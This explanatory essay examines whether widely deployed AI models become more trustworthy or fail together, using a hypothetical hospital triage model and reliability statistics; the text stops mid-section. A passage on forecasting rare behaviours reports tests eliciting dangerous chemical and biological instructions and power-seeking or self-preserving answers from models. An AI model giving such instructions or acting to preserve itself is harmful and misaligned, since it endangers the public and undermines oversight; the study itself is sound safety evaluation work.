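# Does wide deployment make an AI model more trustworthy, or only make its failures happen together?

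## The two claims and what each one needs to be true

Companies that develop large AI models usually offer the same model to many customers. A bank and a hospital may both send their documents to one set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces for a given input. Some people think a model with millions of users is safer than an obscure one, because its flaws have had more chances to come to light. Others think wide use makes a model more dangerous, because any flaw in it is present everywhere it is used.

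Both ideas are older than today's AI models. Engineers who assess control software for power plants and other dangerous machinery have long argued over how much they can learn about a program from its history of use. The worry about shared flaws arose earlier in farming and computer security, and researchers who study hiring and lending call it algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same AI model to read referral letters, in which family doctors ask hospital specialists to see patients. For each letter, the model picks a clinic and decides how urgent the case is. Each hospital receives a hundred letters a day, so the model handles 100,000 a day. Real health services are moving in this direction. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes an AI triage tool in the health service's app that will direct patients to a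 suitable service. In July 2026, The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reported that the tool was expected to reach 200,000 patients over the following year and all users of the app by April 2028.

### Faults and failures

Suppose the model has a weakness: it overlooks anything that a doctor adds below the signature. That weakness is a fault, meaning a defect in a program or model that makes it fail on some inputs. A failure is an occasion on which the system gives a wrong or harmful result. Here it happens when a doctor adds a postscript about sudden weight loss and the model puts the patient in the routine queue. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until some input activates it, and the postscript fault can stay dormant for years in a hospital whose local doctors never write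 postscripts. (Machine-learning papers mostly call a wrong output an "error". In the engineers' vocabulary it is a failure.)

A model can also fail by giving no answer at all. If the servers go down, letters pile up, every hospital knows within the hour, and clerks go back to reading by hand. A misrouted letter, however, looks just like a correctly routed one. Avižienis and colleagues call the stoppage a halt failure and the wrong answer a content failure, and they ask separately whether the system signals the failure to its users. Use therefore exposes outages with little or no checking, but it exposes wrong outputs only if somebody checks them.

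Outages and wrong outputs also coincide for different reasons. If two hospitals run entirely different models in the same data centre, both lose service when the data centre goes down. If they run identical weights on their own machines, their models have the same faults, but the hospitals need not have the same outages.

### The trust claim

A developer's version of the claim that use makes AI safer appears in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI progresses in small steps, the company argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Spelled out for the hospitals, the inference from heavy use to safety needs five things to be true:

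1. Use triggers the faults that matter.
2. Somebody notices the resulting failures.
3. Notice leads to a repair.
4. The repair does not add new faults.
5. Future use resembles past use.

Scale helps most with triggering faults. If one letter in a million triggers a particular fault, a single hospital with a hundred letters a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for the first failure, while the thousand hospitals together would wait ten days. But the gain depends on the variety of the letters as well as their number. If no doctor in the country writes postscripts, even a billion letters won't trigger the postscript fault.

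Failures may also go unnoticed. A patient who waits four months in the wrong queue may get a late diagnosis without anyone tracing the delay to how a letter was sorted. The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a failure and reports it to someone who can repair the fault. It matters a great deal for a fault that appears twice a year, but it need not be high for one that appears every day, since one good report out of hundreds may be enough.

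Next, the report has to reach someone who can correct the fault. The doctor tells the hospital, the hospital tells the firm that sold it the product, and that firm may have to tell another company that trained the model. The repair lag is the time from the report until users run a corrected version. A correction can also introduce new faults. Avižienis and colleagues class maintenance as a development process, so people can put faults into a repaired system in the same ways they put them into a new one. For example, a developer who retrains an AI model to take account of postscripts changes weights that the model also uses for letters without them, which may cause errors on those letters.

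Finally, future use must match past use. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out when an engineer may calculate a program's reliability from its operating history. The mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the record, not just similar. The probability of failure must also be constant, and every failure must be detected, including any masked by another malfunction. A children's hospital that adopts the model because of its record with adults violates the input condition from the first day.

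The trust claim contains two arguments that people tend to treat as one. The first is that people have found and removed many of the model's faults, so fewer remain. The second, the proven-in-use argument, is that a product is safe enough because it has run for a long time with few or no failures. Each repair strengthens the first argument but weakens the second, because the corrected model is a different model with a short history. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* says that a record of operating hours must come from the same software throughout, with "no updated versions!" So a hospital manager who cites both three years of smooth running and monthly updates has less evidence than it seems, and there are limits to what even a clean record of an unchanged program can prove.

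OpenAI also extends its argument from one model to its successor, but it cautions that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

Trusting a model is also different from having good grounds to trust it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and measure it by how far the dependent party lacks means of coping with the other's failures. By that measure, a hospital that has dismissed the clerks who used to read the letters trusts the model very much. A thousand such hospitals show how much people rely on the model, but their reliance is evidence of its trustworthiness only to the extent that the five premises hold.

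### The correlation claim

The opposing worry is that the model's failures will happen together, because copies share faults. If the model overlooks postscripts in one hospital, it overlooks them in all thousand. That alone doesn't make the hospitals fail together, because doctors might write their postscripts on scattered days over many years. Something has to bring the triggering letters to many hospitals at about the same time. Suppose that on a Monday, the company that supplies family doctors with letter-writing software releases a new template that prints test results below the signature. The model would then be overlooking test results in every hospital by that afternoon.

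Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once from a shared cause. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on control systems in nuclear plants, describes the same two ingredients: a latent fault that several systems contain and an event that triggers it. (Nuclear engineers usually say "common-cause failure" and keep "common-mode" for cases in which the systems also fail in the same manner, as copies of one model normally do.) Under the standards the report reviews, failures coincide when the interval between them is too short for repair. If a corrected model takes three months to reach the hospitals, then failures in January and March belong to the same event. A long repair lag therefore weakens the trust claim and strengthens the correlation claim.

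The worry also depends on the premise that harm is worse when it arrives all at once than when it is spread out, which is not obviously true. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed for four months is no worse off because nine thousand others are in the same position. Where harms simply add up, many bad letters sent on one Monday do as much harm as the same number sent over a decade. The premise becomes plausible where people can cope with a few failures but not many, for instance when the misdirected patients all need the same specialists in the same week, or when a neighbouring hospital that would normally have helped has the identical problem. How much the correlation claim matters depends on how steeply the harm rises with the number of simultaneous failures.

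Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If they rely on different algorithms, the state is a polyculture. The words come from farming. A region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one pest, while a region with several crops will probably keep some of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the analogy is obvious but warn that a quick comparison with agriculture is not enough to show that algorithmic monoculture is bad. The two differ even on the surface, since a blight has to spread from plant to plant, whereas the postscript fault is present in every copy from the day of installation. A software update can also fix more or less every copy overnight, but no farmer can cure every field in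 the country that quickly. Hedden and Raghavan deal mostly with hiring and leave medicine to future work because its structure is different, so their verdict does not automatically carry over to the hospitals.

### Three levels of sharing

In the example so far, all thousand hospitals run an identical model. They could instead run models that are only similar, and the correlation claim is weaker the less similar those models are.

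Shared failure is easiest to see when deployments use identical weights. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, describes a model's errors as perfectly correlated when several institutions use it. This is strictly true only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so two hospitals could submit the same letter and get different answers. They would still have the same chance of failure on that letter. If the fault is strong, that chance is close to one and the randomness makes little difference.

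At the next level, the hospitals buy different products that rest on one base model, a general model on which developers build many products. One firm adds its own instructions, another trains the model further on cardiology letters, and a third filters the output. Any of these changes may hide the postscript fault or leave it as it was. Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that base models adapted to many tasks can make standardized errors more likely, and that one reason for the concentration is that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own system. This level is the easiest to misjudge from outside, because two hospitals that buy from rival suppliers have good reason to think they are in a polyculture and may be wrong.

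At the loosest level, different companies train separate models with similar data and methods. Jain and colleagues also count this as monoculture, since their definition covers similar datasets and models. These models share no common file, and the mechanism is less direct. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate two reasons why several models trained on one dataset might all get the same case wrong. Some failures come from unlucky random choices during training, and a second training run on the same data may well avoid them. Other failures come from the data. If the training letters include no patients with a certain rare disease, nothing in the letters distinguishes those patients from healthy ones, and every model trained on them may fail on the same people however often the developer repeats the training.

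Whether separately trained models fail together is an empirical question, but it is hard to measure. Two good models agree on most letters because both are right, and two mediocre ones may agree on the hard letters because those are hard for everybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that before researchers can say models agree too much, they have to choose a null model of independence, which is the pattern of agreement they would expect from unrelated models.

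### How both claims can hold at once

The trust claim is about how often a model fails, while the correlation claim is about how those failures are distributed over days and patients. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that an algorithm can be more accurate case by case and still create a risk of correlated failures when everyone uses it. Some made-up numbers for the hospitals show how this can happen.

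Suppose the shared model misdirects one letter in a thousand, and that without it each hospital would use its own model, which misdirects one in five hundred. Over a hundred days the hospitals receive ten million letters. The shared model misdirects about 10,000 of them and the separate models about 20,000, so the heavily used model is better on average. But if the separate models' faults are unrelated, their failures are spread out at about 200 a day. The shared model's 10,000 failures might all fall on the Monday of the new template, when one letter in ten across the country would be misdirected. The average failure rate cannot rule this out, because the expected total is the same whether or not the failures are connected.

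A similar reversal can happen to a single patient. Suppose a doctor, unhappy with one hospital's answer, sends the same letter to a second. If the hospitals use separate models that each fail independently on one letter in 500, the chance that both are wrong is one in 250,000. Assuming independence is generous, because some letters are hard for any reader. If both hospitals use the shared model and it repeats its answer, the chance stays at one in a thousand. The shared model is therefore 250 times as likely to fail on both readings, although it is half as likely to fail on one. Cohen and colleagues call it a conjunctive error when all of a group's models get the same case wrong, and they observe that someone who seems to have several tries may have something closer to one.

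A manager who chooses a model for one hospital sees the one in a thousand and has no particular reason to ask about the rest. A health ministry does, but it should also consider how sharing a model affects repair. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since a single algorithm produces the outcomes. Much the same could be true of the postscripts. One good report and one corrected model would help all thousand hospitals, while a thousand separate models might need a thousand investigations. However, a botched correction would also reach all the hospitals just as quickly.

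## What a long record of use can and cannot prove

If the hospitals' shared model has sorted a great many letters and nobody has found one in the wrong queue, a hospital considering the model will want to know how low its failure rate must be. Under simple assumptions, this can be calculated precisely.

### The rule of three

Let p stand for the model's probability of failure on demand, the chance that one use, drawn from a stated pattern of use, ends in a failure. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The longer a clean record gets, the harder it is to square with a high p. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance of happening, so the largest p they keep satisfies

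(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n failure-free uses, one can therefore be 95% confident that p is no more than about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Here, 95% confidence means that if p were higher than 3/n, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. Engineers use the same rule for hours of operation. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Bradshaw (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use" [Measuring Software]*, wrote that 3,000 failure-free hours support 95% confidence in an average of one failure per 1,000 hours.

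After a billion uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a billion. At that rate, someone who used the model ten times a day would wait more than 90,000 years, on average, for a failure. But if the model handled a billion uses a day, it would fail about three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year.

The number of users cancels out of this calculation. A day without failures still allows for three the next day, whether a day means a thousand uses or a billion, and a year without failures allows for three the next year. More users tighten the bound on the failure rate per use, but the bound then applies to proportionately more uses. A huge clean record is therefore very reassuring for an individual user but much less so for a regulator, who has to worry about every failure in the country. How much three failures a day would matter depends on their severity,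 since a missed cancer is far more serious than a clumsy summary.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait to see a rare failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Someone testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait falls to 114 years. The paper uses these figures to argue against relying on tests, since a developer can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such an expensive system. A popular AI model runs in many more copies than that, but its users supply the evidence and also suffer the failures.

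### Even odds

A manager may care less about an upper bound than about the chance that next year will also be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a set of beliefs about the rate before any evidence) and updates it. Their prior was flat, meaning that it treats every failure rate as equally plausible, however high. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is then

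t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a clean year gives only even odds of another clean year, and one chance in eleven of ten more clean years. Anyone who wants to be 95% sure of no failure can look ahead only a nineteenth of the length of the record, or about 19 days for a one-year record. This fits the rule of three, since with the flat prior there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

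The flat prior is unrealistic, because an engineer who knows that a careful team built the program has reason to expect a low failure rate from the start. Littlewood and Strigini concede this and try more optimistic priors. In their example, the program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but it has been tested for only a thousand. Of the priors that let the assessor conclude it meets this requirement, one already gives it a 45.8% chance before the test begins, and another gives it 49.9%. The thousand hours of testing therefore add very little to the assessor's initial confidence.

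This matters most for what they call ultra-high dependability, such as a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. With the flat prior, a system must run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before we can give it an even chance of surviving a billion more. They also considered mathematical proofs, records of good engineering practice and backup programs written by separate teams, and concluded that even all of these together would not be enough to show that a system is this dependable. Engineers might succeed in building such a system, but "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been in use for a very long time.

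In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the original message still held, but they objected to readers who had inferred a fixed limit from it, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on how much evidence people can collect about each system. They said cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, so doubt had shifted to whether the testers' equipment could tell right answers from wrong ones. AI models are in a similar position, since there are many uses to learn from but people check far fewer of them.

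Other researchers think the flat prior is too generous. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the chance that p lies in each of several ranges, and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the two approaches for a program that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. A flat prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands. The conservative method requires 46,861, even though the assessor gives each of three ranges the same probability as the flat prior does. The tenfold difference arises entirely because the assessor does not specify how likely p is to lie in different parts of each range.

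### When the assumptions fail

So far we have assumed that every failure was noticed, future use will match past use, the uses were independent and the program has not changed. Relaxing each assumption shows how much of the reassurance depends on it.

Unnoticed failures are the easiest to put into the formula. If d is the detection probability, a failure enters the record with probability p × d per use, so the rule of three limits p × d to 3/n, and the bound on p itself becomes

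3 / (n × d)

If users report one failure in a hundred, a billion uses without a report support an upper bound on the failure rate of three in ten million. At a billion uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. In practice nobody knows the reporting rate very well, and it varies from fault to fault. When it is close to zero, even a very large number of uses without a report proves little.

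Checking a random sample of a model's work can replace a much larger record of unchecked use. If doctors carefully reread 3,000 randomly chosen letters and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model misdirects no more than one in a thousand. If only one in a hundred mistakes led to a complaint, it would take 300,000 letters without a complaint to support the same bound.

The bound doesn't apply to a new pattern of use, because p is an average over the old one. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of letter, which makes up only one in ten billion. There is about a 90% chance that a billion uses will include no such letters. If a change in medical practice then makes them one in a thousand, a model used a billion times a day will fail a million times a day, which no one could have predicted from its clean record.

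Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband assume that the subsystem had worked without error in all 116 Ariane 4 missions. Because of this record, the engineers did less testing. On its first flight in 1996, Ariane 5 accelerated sideways much more than Ariane 4 had. This crashed both the main and the backup guidance computers, and the rocket was lost.

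The way people use a system can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Schäbe and Braband describe a fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, that appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so their growing skill exposed a fault that had been in the machine from the beginning. Users of an AI model likewise learn what it can do and start giving it harder work.

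A long record also proves less about how a model will perform for users whose needs are unlike everyone else's. If a hospital's letters make up one in a thousand of the letters in the record, the hospital's failure rate could be a thousand times the upper bound on the average rate and still be consistent with the record. A billion uses elsewhere without a failure may add very little to the evidence from the hospital's own letters.

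When uses depend on one another, the record contains fewer independent trials than uses. If a million students paste in the same exam question and the model always gives the same answer, they have tested one question. Suppose a billion uses consist of a million different requests, each repeated a thousand times. The rule of three then applies to only a million independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from three in a billion to three in a million. At a billion uses a day, this bound allows 3,000 failures a day, which could be three requests failing a thousand times each.

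Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined cases where an assessor only suspects that tests are dependent. Their example is the safety protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which was the target for the hardwired secondary system. The software-based primary system had a target of one in 1,000. If tests are independent, 99% confidence in the one-in-10,000 target requires about 46,000 failure-free demands.

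They then allowed each test result to depend on the one before. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all the others, so its chance of a clean record is 1 − p no matter how many tests it takes. A system with twice the target failure rate would still pass every test 99.98% of the time.

Salako and Zhao imagined three assessors who began between 60% and 83% confident that the system met the target, and who each gave a 5% chance to this kind of positive dependence. Under the usual assumption of independence, their confidence rises towards certainty as clean tests accumulate, but under the conservative method it peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a good system with independent tests has a small chance of failing each one, so a very long clean record becomes unlikely. A bad system whose results are all linked has nearly the same chance of a clean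 record however long the testing goes on, so it eventually becomes the better explanation. In practice, linked results might mean that the tests were all easy, or that the equipment for checking the answers was broken.

This result is a worst case over the beliefs an assessor might hold, so a long clean record is not always cause for concern. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which the gap is much smaller if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. That assumption may suit a short protection program, but it is hard to apply to a large AI model. A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that in some scenarios a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with a few. A plausible reason is that a few scattered failures show that the tests can find faults.

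The count of failure-free demands restarts with each new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the corrected program for a long time. Starting again from zero may be too lenient. Salako and Muhammad describe an earlier proposal by Littlewood and Wright to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the flat-prior example, one failure then raises the total required from 4,602 demands to 9,229. Because the failure must have happened within the first 4,602, the corrected program always needs more further demands than the 4,602 it would need if the count started again from zero.

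### What proven-in-use rules demand

Engineers have written some of these conditions into standards for proven-in-use arguments. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades systems by safety integrity level. Schäbe and Braband report that the lowest, level 1, requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. The rule of three gives the same figure for a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours.

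*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard's advice on software, in Annex D, is informative rather than normative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Ladkin and Littlewood call its information sparse and sometimes misleading. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* presents the IEC table alongside its equivalent in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. In a worked example, ISO (2012) includes an analysis of product changes as well as target values for the record of use.

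The railway standard EN 50129 likewise combines hours of operation with other evidence. For its two highest safety levels, it recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Adding users cannot shorten the two years. A million machines could log a million hours in one hour, but that record would not show how they perform in next winter's conditions.

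Schäbe and Braband reduce the necessary conditions to those of a good statistical sample. The products compared must be similar and work in similar, typical environments. Every failure must be observable and recorded. The record must also include all the time in use and show when units were out of service. If engineers fix a bug, they usually have to treat the result as a different component.

The Therac-25 would have failed on its number of operating hours alone. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 flawless treatments by the day before the first known overdose, in June 1985. Even if each treatment counts as a full operating hour, that is a sixth of the hours required for the lowest level. By 1987, the machines had been involved in at least six incidents.

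By contrast, a popular AI model with a billion uses a day would pass 300,000 hours in about 26 minutes, if each use counts as one minute of operation. But under the engineers' rules, the number of uses alone is not enough for a proven-in-use argument. The model would struggle to meet the other conditions because its users do many different things with it and don't notice every failure, and its developer keeps updating it.

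### What repair adds

These limits apply to programs that stay the same. The case for heavy use looks stronger if people repair the faults that use reveals. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, observes that real systems are evidently far safer than tests alone can show. Suppose tests can show only that a critical aircraft system fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, failures at that rate could cause up to 500,000 fatal accidents annually. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

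Bishop argues against assuming a constant failure rate, because engineers can remove a software fault from every copy once they understand it. Suppose each failure leads to a successful repair with probability f, and nobody uses the system while engineers work on it. The chance that the repair comes after the first failure is f, after the second (1 − f) × f, and so on. The expected number of failures from one fault is therefore at most 1/f, however many copies are in use and however long they run. If one failure in ten leads to a repair, the fault causes at most ten failures on average. For a program with several such faults, the limit is several times as large.

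In his aircraft example, Bishop assumes one dangerous fault, a one-in-ten chance of repair after each failure and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. If airlines ground the fleet after each failure, he expects ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime. If they keep flying through a three-month repair, he expects at most 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years of growing sales, 0.021 accidents comes to about 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion if nobody repaired the fault.

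Bishop acknowledges that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind. The low figure is an average over the life of the fleet, and the first users may face a much higher risk. The argument also depends on repairs adding no new faults and on an estimate of how many faults there are. One dangerous fault may be a reasonable guess for a thoroughly tested aircraft program, but nobody has a comparable count for a large AI model. If a model had 10,000 faults and only one failure in a hundred led to a repair, there would be a million failures in total, even if those repairs were immediate.

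Bishop's treatment of delayed repair leads to a simple formula for a product in steady use. Let N be the number of uses a day, p the chance that one use triggers a particular fault, d the detection probability and L the repair lag in days. If the first repair works, the expected number of failures from the fault is

1/d + N × p × L

The first term counts failures up to the first report. The second counts failures while users wait for the fix. The table compares two products with the same fault, which occurs in one use in a million. Users report one failure in a hundred, and the fix takes 14 days.

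| | One million uses a day | One billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures up to the first report | 100 | 100 |
| Expected time to the first report | 100 days | 2.4 hours |
| Expected failures during the repair lag | 14 | 14,000 |
| Total expected failures | 114 | 14,100 |

The fault comes to light a thousand times sooner in the larger fleet, but it causes about 124 times as many failures before users get the repair. Each user of the larger fleet is still safer. If everyone uses the product once a day, the fault affects about one user in 71,000 in the large fleet, compared with one in 8,800 in the small one. Sharing one model also causes fewer failures when the total number of uses is the same. A thousand separate models, each with a million uses a day and its own fault of this kind, would produce 114,000 failures, about eight times as many as the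 shared model. Both arrangements produce about 1,000 failures a day at first, but the shared model's failures stop after about a fortnight. However, the shared model's failures all come from one fault, so they affect the same kind of letter everywhere.

Whether developers should focus on detection or repair depends on the size of the fleet. In the small fleet, raising the detection probability from one in a hundred to one in ten cuts total failures from 114 to 24. In the large one, the same change prevents only 90 of 14,100 failures, while cutting the repair lag to a day prevents 13,000. Above about seven million uses a day, more failures happen while developers repair the model than before they discover the problem. How quickly developers repair their models has to be measured, and the formula also assumes that triggering inputs arrive at random, which is not true of an attack or a hidden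 trigger.

Rare faults remain a problem even for the largest fleet. If one use in a trillion triggers a fault, a product with a billion uses a day will fail from it about once every three years, and at the same detection probability the first report will take about 270 years. That delay does little harm if the failure is minor, but it could be very serious if a single failure is catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system that show the same diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, but total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

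### Forecasting rare failures before release

Most failures in a very large fleet happen after the first one is reported, so it is better for developers to find faults before release. But if a test of a thousand queries finds no failures, developers can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below three in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

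A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones and colleagues estimated each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times and answers harmfully once would look safe in most tests, but its elicitation probability is about one in a thousand. They took the ten highest probabilities in a test set, converted each to a score, −log(−log(probability)), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries were. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability in a much larger set.

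The main experiment tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Results from 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest probability that any single query, among 10,000 to 90,000, would elicit those instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only those with the highest probabilities. It also worked fairly well at forecasting when a model given various roles would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

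They also forecast the chance that a large deployment would produce at least one harmful response, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

This improves on counting failures, but it does not take developers as far as a billion uses. The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and a billion queries is six orders of magnitude beyond a thousand. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further but could not check, because generating that many responses would have cost too much. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study new patterns of use, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. A forecast from only ten queries can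 also change noticeably with the choice of test set. Perhaps most important, the tester has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, so nobody would have made a forecast about postscripts without first suspecting that the model overlooked them.

A forecast of how often a failure will happen also does not show what it will look like, and a developer needs examples to repair it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour without waiting for them to turn up. The researchers collected a billion responses from a small language model and set 21 tasks, with behaviours as rare as one response in 100,000. No method both used little computation and reproduced the way the model really misbehaved. Giving the model special instructions took little computation but produced unrepresentative examples. Training the model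 on real examples did better, but collecting those examples took so much sampling that most of the saving in computation was lost. The cases were also easy, because a simple text search could recognise every behaviour.

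## How shared faults change the size of a disaster

A failure rate, even if measured perfectly, doesn't determine how many hospitals will fail on the same day. Suppose a hospital's model fails on a given day if it misdirects so many letters that staff have to sort the whole day's post by hand. Each of the thousand hospitals has a 1% chance of this, so on average ten fail each day, whether or not they share a model. If the failures are independent, the daily number will nearly always be between 2 and 20. If the hospitals share one model that fails everywhere at once, all thousand will fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none will fail on the other days.

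### The spread around the average

Banks have a similar problem, because they need to know how many of their borrowers might default in the same year. Wunderer (2017), in *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools*, derives the variance for a pool of equally risky loans, and the same steps work for hospitals. Let n be the number of hospitals, p the chance that each one fails, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, one hospital's failure gives no information about another's. If ρ is 1, they always fail together. Each hospital contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of failures is therefore

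Var = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average. For the thousand hospitals it is 3.1 when ρ = 0, 31.6 when ρ = 0.1 and 99.5 when ρ = 1. Small correlations matter because there are so many pairs of hospitals. A correlation of 0.001, which nobody would notice by comparing two hospitals, doubles the variance.

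Adding hospitals does not help much. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the share of hospitals that fail stays above three percentage points even with a million hospitals, although the average share is only 1%. There is also little room for negative correlation, where one hospital's failure makes another's less likely. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) shows that the correlation can be as high as 1, but for a thousand hospitals, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, it cannot be lower than −1/999, the value at which exactly ten hospitals fail every day.

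Correlation also produces more days without a failure. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) notes that correlation makes unusually low counts more likely, as well as unusually high ones. With full sharing, a 30-day month has a 74% chance of passing without a failure anywhere in the country. If failures were independent, even a single day without one would occur only about once every 63 years.

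This can make a shared model look much safer than it is. After a month without a failure, someone might count 30,000 hospital-days and use the rule of three to conclude that p is at most 0.01%, when it is actually 1%. But the month contains only 30 independent trials, which support an upper bound of about 10%.

### What the spread costs

If the harms from separate failures simply add up, correlation doesn't change the expected total. Suppose each failure costs a hospital £10,000 in overtime. The average national bill is £100,000 a day at any value of ρ, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

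Now suppose the health ministry has relief staff for 50 hospitals. If hospitals fail independently, that is practically always enough. If they all fail together, 950 hospitals go without help on one day in a hundred, which averages 9.5 hospitals a day. The average number of failures is still ten a day, but the relief staff can cover only one in twenty of them.

The same thing happens whenever harm is convex, meaning that each extra failure does at least as much harm as the one before and some do more. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is the variance of that number plus the square of its mean. That comes to about 110 units a day when ρ = 0, 1,100 when ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 when ρ = 1.

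Backup capacity may also shrink as people rely more on a system. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) give the example of air traffic control in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. Regulators and engineers had not traditionally treated its software as safety-critical, because controllers could take over by hand, but growing traffic was making that harder. A hospital that dismisses its clerks loses the same kind of backup.

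Sometimes, though, a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Suppose every hospital holds a copy of a national patient register, and a failure now means the model sends the register to an outsider. One leak exposes everyone, and further leaks add little harm. The chance of at least one leak on a given day is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, if the hospitals fail independently, but only 1% if they always fail together. Shared faults are much safer in this case, although a 1% daily chance still makes a leak about 97% likely within a year.

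However, this advantage depends on the copies failing on the same days, and even identical copies may not. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely connected copies of the same software. The pair survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appeared only in particular internal states that the two machines did not reach together. This helped Tandem's customers, who needed only one working copy. But if one leak is a catastrophe, a thousand copies reading different letters have many more chances to cause it than one copy does.

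### The same correlation can hide different disasters

The correlation between pairs of hospitals does not determine how bad the worst day will be. Consider two patterns that both have p = 1% and ρ = 0.1:

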